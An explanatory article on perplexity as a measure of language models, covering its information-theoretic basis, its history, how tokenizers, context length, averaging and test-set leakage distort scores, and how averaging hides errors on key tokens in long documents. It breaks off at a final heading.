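# Perplexity as a measure of language models, and what it misses about meaning and variety

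## What perplexity is and where it came from

A language model is a program that reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and the fixed list of tokens a model uses is its vocabulary. The probabilities over the whole vocabulary sum to 1. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A good model puts much of its probability on continuations like "blue" or "clear" and almost none on "refrigerator".

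Perplexity condenses those predictions into one number. It depends only on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in some text. High probabilities give a low perplexity, so lower is better. Jurafsky and Martin call it the standard "intrinsic" metric for language models, meaning that it measures a model by itself, without building it into a translator or a speech recogniser to see whether the application improves. Perplexity leaves some things out, chiefly the meaning of a text and the variety of a model's output.

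### Surprisal, entropy and cross-entropy

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next:

surprisal(x) = −log Q(x)

Here Q(x) is the model's probability for token x, given everything before it. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The definition uses a logarithm because the probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities for all its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

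Jurafsky and Martin show the arithmetic with a small model that predicts each word from only the one before it. Its probabilities come from questions people asked a restaurant information system in Berkeley. For the sentence "I want English food", it gives the four words probabilities of 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011 and 0.5, and gives 0.68 to the sentence ending there. The surprisals are 2.0, 1.6, 9.8, 1.0 and 0.6 bits. Two thirds of the total comes from "English", which rarely followed "want" in those questions.

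Entropy is the average surprisal for a predictor that knows the true probabilities P:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

Entropy measures how unpredictable a source of messages is. In the textbook example, a bettor sends a bookmaker short messages, each naming one of eight horses. If the bettor picks every horse equally often, the entropy is 3 bits, and no code can average fewer than three binary digits per message. If instead the favourite gets 1/2 of the bets, the next three horses get 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the last four get 1/64 each, the entropy is 2 bits. A code that uses one digit for the favourite and up to six for the least likely horses can then average two digits per message.

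Cross-entropy is the average surprisal when the data follow P but the predictions come from some other distribution Q:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log Q(x)

A bettor with the lopsided habits who sticks to the three-digit code spends 3 bits per message where 2 would do. The wasted bit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, the average extra surprisal from predicting data with the wrong distribution:

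D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Put together, these give the identity on which most of the theory of perplexity rests:

H(P, Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. It also depends on which distribution supplies the data. If the two distributions swap places, so that the bettor spreads the bets evenly but uses the code made for lopsided ones, the messages average 4.25 digits when 3 would be enough, a waste of 1.25 bits instead of 1.

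For a language model, P is the unknown distribution of human text, and the average surprisal per token is called the cross-entropy loss. Training lowers this loss, but as The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* explains, it can reduce only the divergence, because the model cannot change the entropy of the text. Even a perfect model of English would therefore have a loss above zero, and a loss figure alone does not show how much comes from the model's error and how much from the unpredictability of the language. Comparing two models on the same text is more informative, because the entropy term is the same for both and the difference between their losses comes only from the divergence.

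### From average surprisal to perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over the N tokens of a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log Q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

The exponential must use the same base as the logarithm, which is e for natural logarithms (used by most software) and 2 for bits. Both give the same perplexity. The restaurant sentence has about 15 bits of surprisal over five tokens, counting the end of the sentence, which gives about 3 bits per token and a perplexity of about 8. Perplexity rises whenever cross-entropy loss rises, so the two rank models identically. The gaps between models look different, though, because reducing the loss by one bit halves the perplexity, whether from 200 to 100 or from 8 to 4.

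People usually interpret perplexity by comparison with a fair die. Each face of a die with k sides has probability 1/k, so every roll has a surprisal of log k, and the exponential of that is k. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in predicting the rolls of a fair eight-sided die. Jurafsky and Martin use a toy language with three words (red, green and blue). A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue", although all three words are still possible at every step.

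The notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* work out the extreme cases. A model that gave the whole text probability 1 would have a perplexity of 1, which never happens in practice "because in reality anyone could say anything at any time". A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V words has perplexity V. A model that gives even one token in the text probability zero has infinite perplexity.

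The die comparison only describes an average. Perplexity is not the number of plausible next words, and 1 divided by the perplexity is not the chance of guessing right. If one of two outcomes has probability 0.9, the perplexity is 1.38, and 1 divided by 1.38 is 72%, but someone who always bets on the likelier outcome wins 90% of the time. Individual predictions can also differ greatly from the average. In the restaurant sentence, no token had a surprisal near the average of 3 bits, because four were easier to predict and one was much harder.

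### Shannon's guessing experiments

Measuring a text by how well someone can predict it goes back to Claude Shannon, a founder of information theory. He had defined the entropy of a language in an earlier paper and estimated it for English from tables of letter frequencies, but such tables capture only short-range patterns. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he turned to people instead, reasoning that any speaker of a language has an enormous knowledge of its statistics.

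In the simplest version, a subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, learning the right answer after each guess. The subject got 89 of 129 letters right, counting spaces as letters. Most errors fell at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in the most ways. In a second version, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Those numbers hold the same information as the text, because an identical twin of the subject, guessing in the same order, could turn them back into letters. They are mostly ones, so they take few bits to encode. Shannon used how often the subject was right on the first guess, the second guess and so on to derive upper and lower bounds on the entropy.

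With 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and the preceding 100 letters known to the subject, Shannon's upper and lower bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter, compared with about 4 bits from letter frequencies alone. In terms of perplexity, a word Shannon did not use, context reduced the uncertainty from about 16 equally likely letters to between 1.5 and 2.5. The samples were small, and Shannon warned of considerable sampling error. He had also proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, though rough calculations persuaded him that it held for his human subject.

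### From the difficulty of a task to the quality of a model

The word perplexity came from IBM, where Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, took over a new speech recognition group in 1972. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalled that the group began with artificial languages. A small network of states produced sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol", people read them aloud, and the machine had to recover the words. Other groups, funded by the US defence research agency ARPA, used different artificial languages, so the field needed a way to compare how hard the tasks were. The ARPA groups used the branching factor, the average number of ways to continue from each state of the network. Jelinek called this a "false measure". A plain average over states leaves out how likely each continuation is, and a state with hundreds of continuations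 raises the average even if sentences rarely pass through it.

At a meeting of the Acoustical Society of America in 1977, Jelinek and colleagues proposed perplexity as the replacement, using counterexamples to show that vocabulary size and branching factors both fail. Their figures for three recognition tasks make the point:

| Task | Vocabulary (words) | Dynamic branching factor | Perplexity per word |
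|---|---|---|---|
| IBM-Raleigh | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 |
| CMU-AIX05 | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 |
| IBM-Lasers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 |

The CMU task has four times the vocabulary of the Raleigh task and nearly five times the branching factor, but it is slightly easier as measured by perplexity. The Lasers task has almost the same vocabulary size as the CMU task but more than three times its perplexity. Jelinek and colleagues conceded that perplexity had weaknesses too. Jelinek later mentioned that it ignores how words sound, even though two words that sound alike may be harder for a recogniser to tell apart than ten that do not.

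In these artificial languages, the designers knew every probability exactly, so perplexity measured only the difficulty of the task. Around 1978, the IBM group moved on to sentences from the company's own correspondence, whose true probabilities were unknown. The group estimated them with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. A perplexity computed from estimated probabilities is the exponential of a cross-entropy, and by the identity above it reflects both the difficulty of the text and the error of the model. It can therefore be used to compare tasks if the model stays the same, or models if the text stays the same.

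The second use, judging models, gradually took over. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, also from IBM, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) still described perplexity as a common measure of how hard a recognition task is. But they called cross-entropy on a test sample a "natural quantitative measure of the predictive power of the model", and they proposed that everyone use the same sample, the Brown Corpus, which contains about a million words of prose printed in 1961. Their own trigram model, trained on 583 million words from other sources, reached 1.75 bits per character, and they invited others to beat it. Shannon's human guesser did better, although Shannon used an alphabet of 27 characters and they used 95 printable characters. By 1997, Ueberla's *Towards an Improved Performance Measure for Language Models* listed both uses, with judging models first.

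Jurafsky and Martin used perplexity to compare three language models. They trained the models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million words from the same paper. The model that used only word frequencies had a perplexity of 962, the one that also used the previous word had 170, and the trigram model had 109. The test text was the same for all three, so the differences come from the models.

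### Held-out and generative perplexity

All the model comparisons so far use held-out perplexity, in which the model under test scores human text that its developers kept out of its training. Much of the confusion in the literature comes from mixing this up with generative perplexity, in which the model under test writes the text and a second, fixed model, the scorer, computes that text's perplexity. The scorer is often GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019. Researchers use generative perplexity mainly for diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text in parallel and generally can't compute the exact probability of a given text. Franca and Tong (2026) compare the two measures in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*. The logarithm of held-out perplexity is, per token, the entropy H(P) plus the divergence D(P‖Q), with P for human text and Q for the model under test. For generative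 perplexity it is H(G) + D(G‖R), with G for the texts that the model under test produces and R for the scorer. H(P) is the same for every model, but H(G) depends on the model's own output, so a model can lower its generative perplexity just by writing less varied text. The divergence is also averaged over generated text instead of human text. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for diffusion language models, therefore warns that generative perplexity "is not the generating model's held-out perplexity". To interpret a perplexity figure in a paper, the reader needs to know who wrote the text and which model scored it.

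## How a perplexity score is computed from a text

To compute a held-out perplexity, an evaluator needs a text, a trained model and the model's tokenizer, which is the program that cuts text into tokens. There are three steps:

1. The tokenizer cuts the text into tokens.
2. At each position, the evaluator reads off the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next.
3. The evaluator turns these probabilities into surprisals, averages them and takes the exponential of the average.

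Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, which add up to 7 bits, or 1.75 bits per token. The perplexity is 2 to the power of 1.75, or about 3.36. The machine learning author Sebastian Raschka gives an equivalent formula without logarithms, the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities. Here the product of the inverse probabilities is 2 × 4 × 8 × 2 = 128, and its fourth root is again about 3.36.

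The text already exists, so the model doesn't generate anything during this calculation, and a transformer (the standard design for language models) can return its predictions for every position in a long stretch of text at once. Nothing comes before the first token, so an evaluator can leave it out of the average, as the software company Hugging Face does in *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, or put a start marker in front of the text.

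Perplexity must be computed from the model's original probabilities. People often adjust these when generating text, for example by setting the probabilities of all but the k most likely tokens to zero, and Raschka warns against doing this when computing perplexity. A single token outside the top k would make the result infinite. The procedure also assumes that the model predicts from left to right. Perplexity is not well defined for models like BERT, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. For diffusion language models, researchers can usually compute only a bound on a text's probability.

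### The tokenizer changes the score

Now suppose a second model's tokenizer cuts the same text into two longer tokens. The model gives them probabilities of 1/8 and 1/16, so the probability of the whole text is 1/128, as before. The total surprisal is still 7 bits, but the average is now 3.5 bits per token, so the perplexity is 2 to the power of 3.5, or about 11.3. The score has more than tripled, although both models predicted the text equally well.

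The same effect appears in trained models. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compared 50 small models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, on translations of the same sentences. A tokenizer with a smaller vocabulary has fewer long tokens, so it cuts a text into more pieces. The models with smaller vocabularies ranked better by perplexity, regardless of language.

The usual remedy is to divide the total surprisal by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it. In the common UTF-8 encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte. The result is called bits per byte:

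bits per byte = total surprisal in bits / number of bytes = (tokens / bytes) × (bits per token)

If the example text is 14 bytes long, the first tokenizer gives 4/14 × 1.75 = 0.5 bits per byte and the second gives 2/14 × 3.5 = 0.5, because the token count cancels out. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) explains that the number of bytes is a property of the raw text, so it is the same for every tokenizer. A loss in natural-logarithm units must also be divided by ln 2, or about 0.693, to convert it to bits.

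### The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark

Taylor and McCoy tried to solve the same problem while keeping the familiar perplexity scale. Their Weighted Perplexity Benchmark spreads each model's total surprisal over the number of tokens that one reference tokenizer produces. If the reference tokenizer cuts the text into n_A tokens and the model's own tokenizer cuts it into n_B, then

normalised perplexity = perplexity^(n_B / n_A)

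If we use the two-token version as the reference in the example above, the first model's perplexity becomes 3.36 squared, or 11.3, and the two models have equal perplexity, as they should.

Taylor and McCoy applied the formula to 18 models on WikiText-2, a small test set of Wikipedia articles, with Llama 3's tokenizer as the reference. Some of their results:

| Model | Tokens in the text | Perplexity | Normalised perplexity |
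|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 288,768 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| DeepSeek V2 | 305,152 | 3.98 | 4.30 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.10 | 4.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.74 | 4.90 |

Mixtral's tokenizer produces 13.8% more tokens than Llama's. Normalisation raises Mixtral 8x7B's perplexity by 21.6%, the largest change in the study. The model seems clearly better than Gemma 3 27B on raw perplexity, but it is slightly worse after normalisation. The correction raises perplexity to a power, so the percentage change also depends on the perplexity itself. Mixtral 8x22B has the same tokenizer but a lower perplexity, and its score rises by 16.3%.

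The normalised score ranks models on a given text exactly as bits per byte would, because both divide the total surprisal by a number that is the same for every model. But its value depends on the reference tokenizer, so anyone who quotes it has to say which one they used. Taylor and McCoy also acknowledge that the evidence is limited to one small test set.

### What bits per byte does not fix

Bits per byte still counts only one way of splitting the text into tokens. A model whose tokenizer splits "raining" into "rain" and "ing" may also give some probability to "ra", "in" and "ing", which spell the same word. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued for adding up the probabilities of all possible splits, because a single split understates the probability of the text. The error is typically below 0.5%, according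 to measurements cited by Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) in *Paloma*.

Scores per byte are harder to compare between languages. Khmer characters typically take three bytes each, so a Khmer text can have many more bytes than its English translation, and the same total surprisal then gives a lower score per byte. Chinese texts are short in bytes, which raises the score, and bits per byte consistently ranked the Chinese models last in the experiments of *Apples to Apples?*. *Apples to Apples?* recommends comparing the total surprisal of whole sentences that are translations of each other, without dividing by length. This total did not correlate significantly with the number of bytes, characters or tokens.

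Even within one language, some tokenizers give better bits-per-byte scores than others before any training. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, considered untrained models that give every token in a vocabulary of V tokens the same probability, so that encoding each token takes log₂ V bits. A larger vocabulary increases the bits per token but reduces the number of tokens, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the score was best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. At a vocabulary of 200,000, two published tokenizers differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

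A tokenizer is itself fitted to data, so common strings become single tokens. As a result, even uniform guessing over the vocabulary gives common text a higher probability than random bytes. If a tokenizer instead cuts text into blocks of equal length, uniform guessing always scores 8 bits per byte.

Schaeffer and Koyejo proved that no metric can avoid this without giving up something else. They list three desirable properties: only the true distribution of texts gets the best expected score, two models get the same score if they assign the same probability to each text, and all untrained models get the same score. But untrained models with different tokenizers usually assign different probabilities to the same text. A metric with the first two properties must give such models different scores, so it cannot have the third. Bits per byte is a metric of this kind.

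The tokenizer's effect on perplexity belongs in a comparison of how well complete systems predict English, but it distorts a measurement of how much the network learned in training.

### How much context the model sees

Every model has a maximum input length, and most test sets are longer. GPT-2 Large, for example, can process 1,024 tokens at a time. The fastest approach is to split the text into chunks of that length and score each one independently, but the model then predicts the beginning of every chunk with little or no context. A Hugging Face forum post, *Guide*, illustrates this with the sentence "Hugging Face is a startup based in New York City and Paris" and a model limited to six tokens. The second chunk starts at "in", which the model has to predict without seeing the six words before it.

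The alternative is a sliding window, in which consecutive inputs overlap. Hugging Face moved a 1,024-token window forward by 512 tokens at a time. After the first window, the first half of each input served only as context, and the second half counted towards the score. Overlapping the inputs, with no other change, lowered GPT-2 Large's perplexity on WikiText-2 by 15%, from 19.44 with separate chunks to 16.44. Moving the window by one token at a time would give each token as much context as possible, but it would need a separate run of the model for every token.

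Evaluators must also choose whether to score documents separately or join them into one long input, where the end of one document becomes context for the next. Magnusson and colleagues scored them separately and without overlap, because this takes less computation and, in their view, is closer to how people use models.

Even then, short documents tend to have higher perplexities. In Paloma's data, brief posts from the social network Gab had high perplexities, while long discussion threads from the forum 4chan had low ones. Magnusson and colleagues think this probably has more to do with length than with the kind of language on the two sites. For similar reasons, The Gradient advises researchers to state the context length whenever they report a perplexity.

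### Which tokens count, and how to average them

An evaluator can score every token of a text or only some of them. *Perplexity*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, describes both options. In "The capital of France is Paris", the software can score the whole sentence, or only "Paris" with the rest as context. Scoring only "Paris" is closer to a test of knowledge because it leaves out the surprisal of the context. The score is misleading if the answer also appears in the context, which Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, the documentation of an open model-building project, lists as a common error.

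With more than one text, the method of averaging matters too. Suppose one text has 900 tokens and a perplexity of 10, and another has 100 tokens and a perplexity of 1,000. Three common methods give very different results:

- Pooling all 1,000 tokens gives a perplexity of about 16, because the long text dominates.
- The geometric mean of the two perplexities, which gives each text equal weight, is 100.
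- The ordinary mean of the two perplexities is 505, because the harder text dominates.

UK AISI offers the first two in Inspect. Magnusson and colleagues use pooling for their overall figures and the ordinary mean to weight every domain equally.

Formatting can also distort the score. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, which plain text lacks. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, reports that one model's perplexity on ordinary text rose slightly after instruction tuning, and attributes this to the missing chat format. Adding the markers doesn't help when the aim is to score plain text, because they add tokens and change the context. Inspect's documentation therefore recommends sending the raw text.

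### Text that leaked into training

Held-out perplexity is meaningful only if the model was not trained on the text. Public test sets often turn up in training data because developers collect that data from the web. Magnusson and colleagues cite earlier work in which near-copies of test documents in the training data lowered perplexity on those documents by several points.

For their own models, they searched the training data for paragraphs that also appear in the test data. They ignored paragraphs of fewer than 13 words or symbols, which may match by chance, and removed every training document that contained a match. This eliminated at most 2.8% of the documents in any of the six training corpora. The search finds only exact copies, and they did not apply it to code, where short lines often recur. It also tends to remove long works that people often quote, such as Martin Luther King's "I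 Have a Dream" speech.

Private test sets are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement. For example, the figures that OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) come from the company's internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

### Why one test corpus is not enough

A perplexity score measures how well a model predicts one particular kind of text. In 2023, most researchers still reported it for a portion of their own training corpus, or for one or two traditional test sets. Magnusson and colleagues built Paloma to show what those scores miss. It covers 546 domains of English and code from 16 sources. A domain might be a single Reddit forum, a programming language or an academic field. Most domains have about 100,000 tokens each, so that small ones still affect the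 total.

To isolate the effect of training data, they trained six one-billion-parameter models with the same tokenizer, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different corpus. Three of the corpora contained only text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the other three also included sources such as books, academic papers and code.

The models trained only on Common Crawl failed badly in some domains. One of them had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers, which gave no reason to suspect a problem, but 391,171 on another collection, from arXiv. The second score is far worse than the roughly 50,000 that uniform guessing over the vocabulary would have produced. The two collections overlap in subject matter, but the arXiv papers contain a lot of LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset formulas, and the filters that cleaned the web data had probably removed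 most text of that kind.

Between about 20 billion and 150 billion training tokens, two of the Common Crawl models got worse on some domains, one on 65 and the other on 43. In a separate comparison of Pythia models, larger models did better on every domain, but the domain that gained most improved about twice as fast as the one that gained least. Magnusson and colleagues also broke the loss down by vocabulary entry and found that 5% of the entries accounted for about half of it.

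An overall score therefore depends on the mixture of texts used to compute it. Paloma's total, for example, puts models trained only on Common Crawl at a disadvantage, because most of its domains come from outside Common Crawl. No single source ranked the six models in the same order as all eight question-answering and reasoning tests that the researchers tried. This result is weak evidence, because there were only six models and the test rankings shifted from one checkpoint to the next.

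Paloma's models are small by current standards, but its texts are still in use:

- *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) uses parts of it to match the test text to the training text, so that models trained on Wikipedia, for example, get a score on Wikipedia.
- *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports both perplexity and bits per byte on seven of its sources, to check that extra training has not damaged a model's general predictions.
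- *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) draws most of its test texts from Paloma, and found that a model's loss in training failed to predict its ability to handle long inputs.
- *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses a set of 18,523 documents, originally assembled for the OLMo 3 models, whose sources largely overlap with Paloma's.

Marin's software assigns each token's loss to the bytes the token covers, so it can compare two models with different tokenizers on the same stretch of text. It reports the gap between the models for each kind of text and lists the documents with the worst results.

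### When two perplexities are comparable

An evaluator can compare two perplexities directly only under these conditions:

- **The text is the same, after the same preprocessing.** The standard version of the Penn Treebank, a classic test set of *Wall Street Journal* articles, replaces uncommon words with a single "unknown" token. This makes it easier to predict than the original articles.
- **The tokenizer is the same.** If it is not, bits per byte is the better measure, as long as the text is the same.
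- **The context is the same.** This covers the length of the window, the overlap between windows and whether context carries over from one document to the next.
- **The same tokens count, with the same averaging.** With sliding windows, each token should count once, even if it appears in several windows.
- **Neither model trained on the text.** Outsiders often cannot check this, because many developers keep their training data secret.
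- **Both models get the text in the same format.** Even then, a comparison between a base model and a chat model on plain text favours the base model.

The gap must also be larger than the variation between samples of text. Magnusson and colleagues measured that variation by drawing 20 samples of each size from a web corpus, and used the result to set a target of at least a million tokens per source.

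If all of this holds, the model with the lower perplexity predicts the text better, but the reason may still be unclear. To attribute the difference to the training data, for example, researchers also have to match the models' size, the number of training tokens and, where possible, the order of the data. When they compare half-trained models, they also have to account for the training schedule. Many schedules reduce the size of the learning steps towards the end, which makes the loss fall faster, so a model near the end of its schedule has an advantage over one in the middle.

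## How averaging over tokens hides important errors

Even when two perplexities are fully comparable, each is an average that counts every token equally, regardless of its importance. Suppose a 1,000-token company report contains one figure that decides whether a reader buys the shares. Two models predict the rest of the report equally well, but one gives the correct figure a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.001. The surprisal of that token differs by ln(0.9/0.001), or about 6.8 nats (the unit of surprisal with natural logarithms), but the average loss over 1,000 tokens differs by only 0.0068 nats. If the first model has a perplexity of 10, the second has 10.07.

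A third model could also have a perplexity of 10.07 if it gave every token in the report about 0.7% less probability than the first model does. It would still give the figure a probability of 0.89. The average doesn't distinguish this model from the one that missed the figure. It also doesn't distinguish a missed figure from a missed "however", if the two words had the same probabilities.

A single error affects perplexity less in a longer text. In a ten-token sentence, the same drop in one token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001 would raise perplexity from 10 to 19.7. In a document of 100,000 tokens, it would raise perplexity from 10 to 10.0007.

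The individual surprisals still contain the missing information, so one remedy is to examine them before averaging. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) does this with pairs of prompts that differ in only a few "pivotal" tokens, which determine whether a sentence is ambiguous. The method records the perplexity of each token and computes the share of the difference between the two prompts that comes from the pivotal tokens. A share of 1 means that they account for all of it. A share near 0 means that the score changed because of other words, so a difference in the expected direction would be poor evidence that the model had noticed the ambiguity.

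Speech researchers have also moved away from a single average. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes replacements for global perplexity that agree better with human ratings of generated speech. Under the new measures, the gap between the best model and human speech is much smaller.

### Why perplexity can miss failures on long documents

The best evidence on the effects of weighting every token equally comes from long inputs. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that a low perplexity may reflect only how well the model handles nearby text. Most words in a long document are predictable from the last few sentences, so a model can do well on average while making little use of anything earlier. Developers have often supported claims about context windows of 32,000 tokens or more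 by showing that perplexity stays low at that length, but this may not show that the model uses the whole window.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, tested this explanation on LongEval, a benchmark in which a model has to find a named line in a long list and report the number stored there. The correct response contains a lot of boilerplate, such as "the register content in line tender-clause is", followed by the number. A model can copy the boilerplate from the question, but it needs the distant line for the number. Fang and colleagues therefore computed perplexity separately for the number and for the rest of the response.

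The accuracy of CLEX-7B, a model adapted for long inputs, fell from 82% on prompts of 2,000 tokens to 24% on prompts of 28,000. The perplexity of the number rose from 1.31 to 2.59, but the perplexity of the other tokens barely changed, from 2.22 to 2.24, so it did not reflect the drop in accuracy. A second model, Yi-6B, showed the same pattern less clearly.

### LongPPL

Ordinary documents don't come with the important tokens marked. Fang and colleagues find them by having a strong model, the evaluator, predict each token twice, once with the whole preceding text and once with only the last K tokens. They then compute two quantities:

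long-short difference = log P(x | full context) − log P(x | last K tokens)

long-context likelihood = log P(x | full context)

A token counts as a key token if its long-short difference is above 2 and its long-context likelihood is above −2, both measured in natural logarithms. This means the distant text must make the token more than about 7.4 times as likely, and the evaluator must assign it a probability above about 13.5% when given the full text. The second condition removes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the full text. On LongEval, where the right answers are known, the long-short difference alone separated answer tokens from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, and the two conditions together reached 98.2%.

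LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens only. In GovReport, a collection of US government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens have a long-short difference above 2, so ordinary perplexity mostly averages over tokens that have little to do with long-range reading.

Fang and colleagues computed both measures for nine models on 50 of these reports, each up to 32,000 tokens long, and compared the results with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. They used Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the evaluator and set K to 4,096. A good measure should have a correlation close to −1 with the benchmark scores, since models with lower perplexity should score higher.

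| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity on repeated phrases only | −0.41 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| All tokens, weighted by their gain from distant text | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

On two of the benchmarks, models with worse ordinary perplexity did slightly better. Phi-3-small had the highest ordinary perplexity of the nine (5.42) and Yarn-7B one of the lowest (4.17), but on the key tokens Phi-3-small had a perplexity of 2.98 and Yarn-7B 3.67. The second row of the table shows that the ability to repeat phrases from earlier in the text, a simpler explanation of what LongPPL measures, accounts for little of the result.

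Part of the contrast may arise because the nine models use several different tokenizers, which makes their ordinary perplexities hard to compare. Nine models is also a small sample for a correlation, although the result held up with other evaluators. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the evaluator, the correlations were −0.96, −0.89 and −0.90.

LongPPL depends on its evaluator in a more basic way, because the evaluator determines which tokens are scored. When Fang and colleagues used each model to select its own key tokens, most of the scores fell between 1.64 and 1.68 and no longer separated good models from bad ones. This is to be expected, because a model used this way selects only tokens that it can predict from distant text. With an outside evaluator, every model is scored on the same tokens, but these include only tokens that the evaluator can predict, so a better model's ability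 to predict other tokens doesn't improve its score.

LongPPL also needs enough key tokens to average over. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips texts with fewer than ten key tokens because their scores occasionally become extremely large. LongPPL has no advantage over ordinary perplexity on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used two versions of it to compare ways of writing out reasoning steps, and they had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

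Distant text also helps a model predict tokens other than the key ones. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context made over 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings, and that more tokens became easier than harder. This is compatible with the figures from GovReport, because most of these gains can be small. Perplexity can therefore fall on longer inputs because many tokens become slightly easier to predict, while the tokens that a reader would need the distant text for change little.

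Training has the same weakness because the cross-entropy loss also averages over tokens with equal weight. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with a modified loss that gives up to five times the normal weight to tokens that distant text makes more likely. After 100 training steps on books, the model reached 46% on LongEval, compared with 24% with the ordinary loss. On LongBench, which has a wider range of tasks, the gain was only 0.6 points.

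### When ordinary perplexity does track long-context ability

Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, viewed ordinary perplexity more favourably. They suspected that earlier studies had found no correlation between perplexity and performance on long-context tasks because those studies compared models with different origins and training data. So they used various published methods to extend the context window of a single model, Llama 2 7B, mostly from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000. Perplexity on books then broadly tracked performance on long-context tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) counts this among the results that have re-established perplexity as a useful indicator.

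The detailed figures, including these results at 32,000 tokens, support a weaker conclusion. In the "needle" test, the model must find one sentence hidden in a long text. RULER is a set of harder tasks of that kind.

| Method | Perplexity | Needle | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK-32K | 5.79 | 83.7 | 59.42 |
| CLEX | 5.82 | 71.1 | 52.17 |
| Position Interpolation | 5.85 | 42.1 | 57.66 |
| YaRN | 5.85 | 46.7 | 36.95 |
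| LM-Infinite | 6.71 | 23.9 | 12.34 |
| Landmark Attention | 8.13 | 50.9 | 13.56 |
| LongLoRA | 9.89 | 20.3 | 3.53 |

Large gaps in perplexity do go with large gaps in RULER scores, but Position Interpolation and YaRN have almost the same perplexity (5.95 and 5.93) and differ by more than 20 points on RULER. LM-Infinite restricts the model to a few tokens from the beginning of the text and a window of recent ones, so the model cannot see most of a 32,000-token input. Its perplexity is only 16% higher than the best method's, but its RULER score is about a fifth as high. Lu and colleagues recommend testing such methods on actual tasks at different lengths.

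*Cracks in the Foundation* used a stricter design than the nine-model comparison. It compares 26 models of seven to eight billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order with the same tokenizer, which removes the tokenizer problem. The models differ only in design details, such as whether some layers attend to only the most recent 4,096 tokens. After an identical phase of training on long texts, their scores on HELMET, another long-context benchmark, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at 32,000 tokens.

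The loss at the end of the long-text phase explained 6% of the variation in these scores, while the loss at the end of ordinary training, before that phase, explained 29%. Held-out perplexity, also measured before the long-text phase, explained between almost none and 39% of the variation, depending on the test text. Perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia articles was the best predictor. Perplexity on academic papers and code, which might be expected to contain more long-range dependencies, explained 20% at most.

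LongPPL agreed closely with HELMET and RULER in this study, though not in every case. The model with the third-best HELMET score, 53.7, had a LongPPL of 4.28, which is worse than the 3.83 of a model that scored 42.9 on HELMET. Picking out the right tokens therefore removes much of the problem, but perplexity still can't replace testing a model on the task.

### A wrong copy with almost the same perplexity

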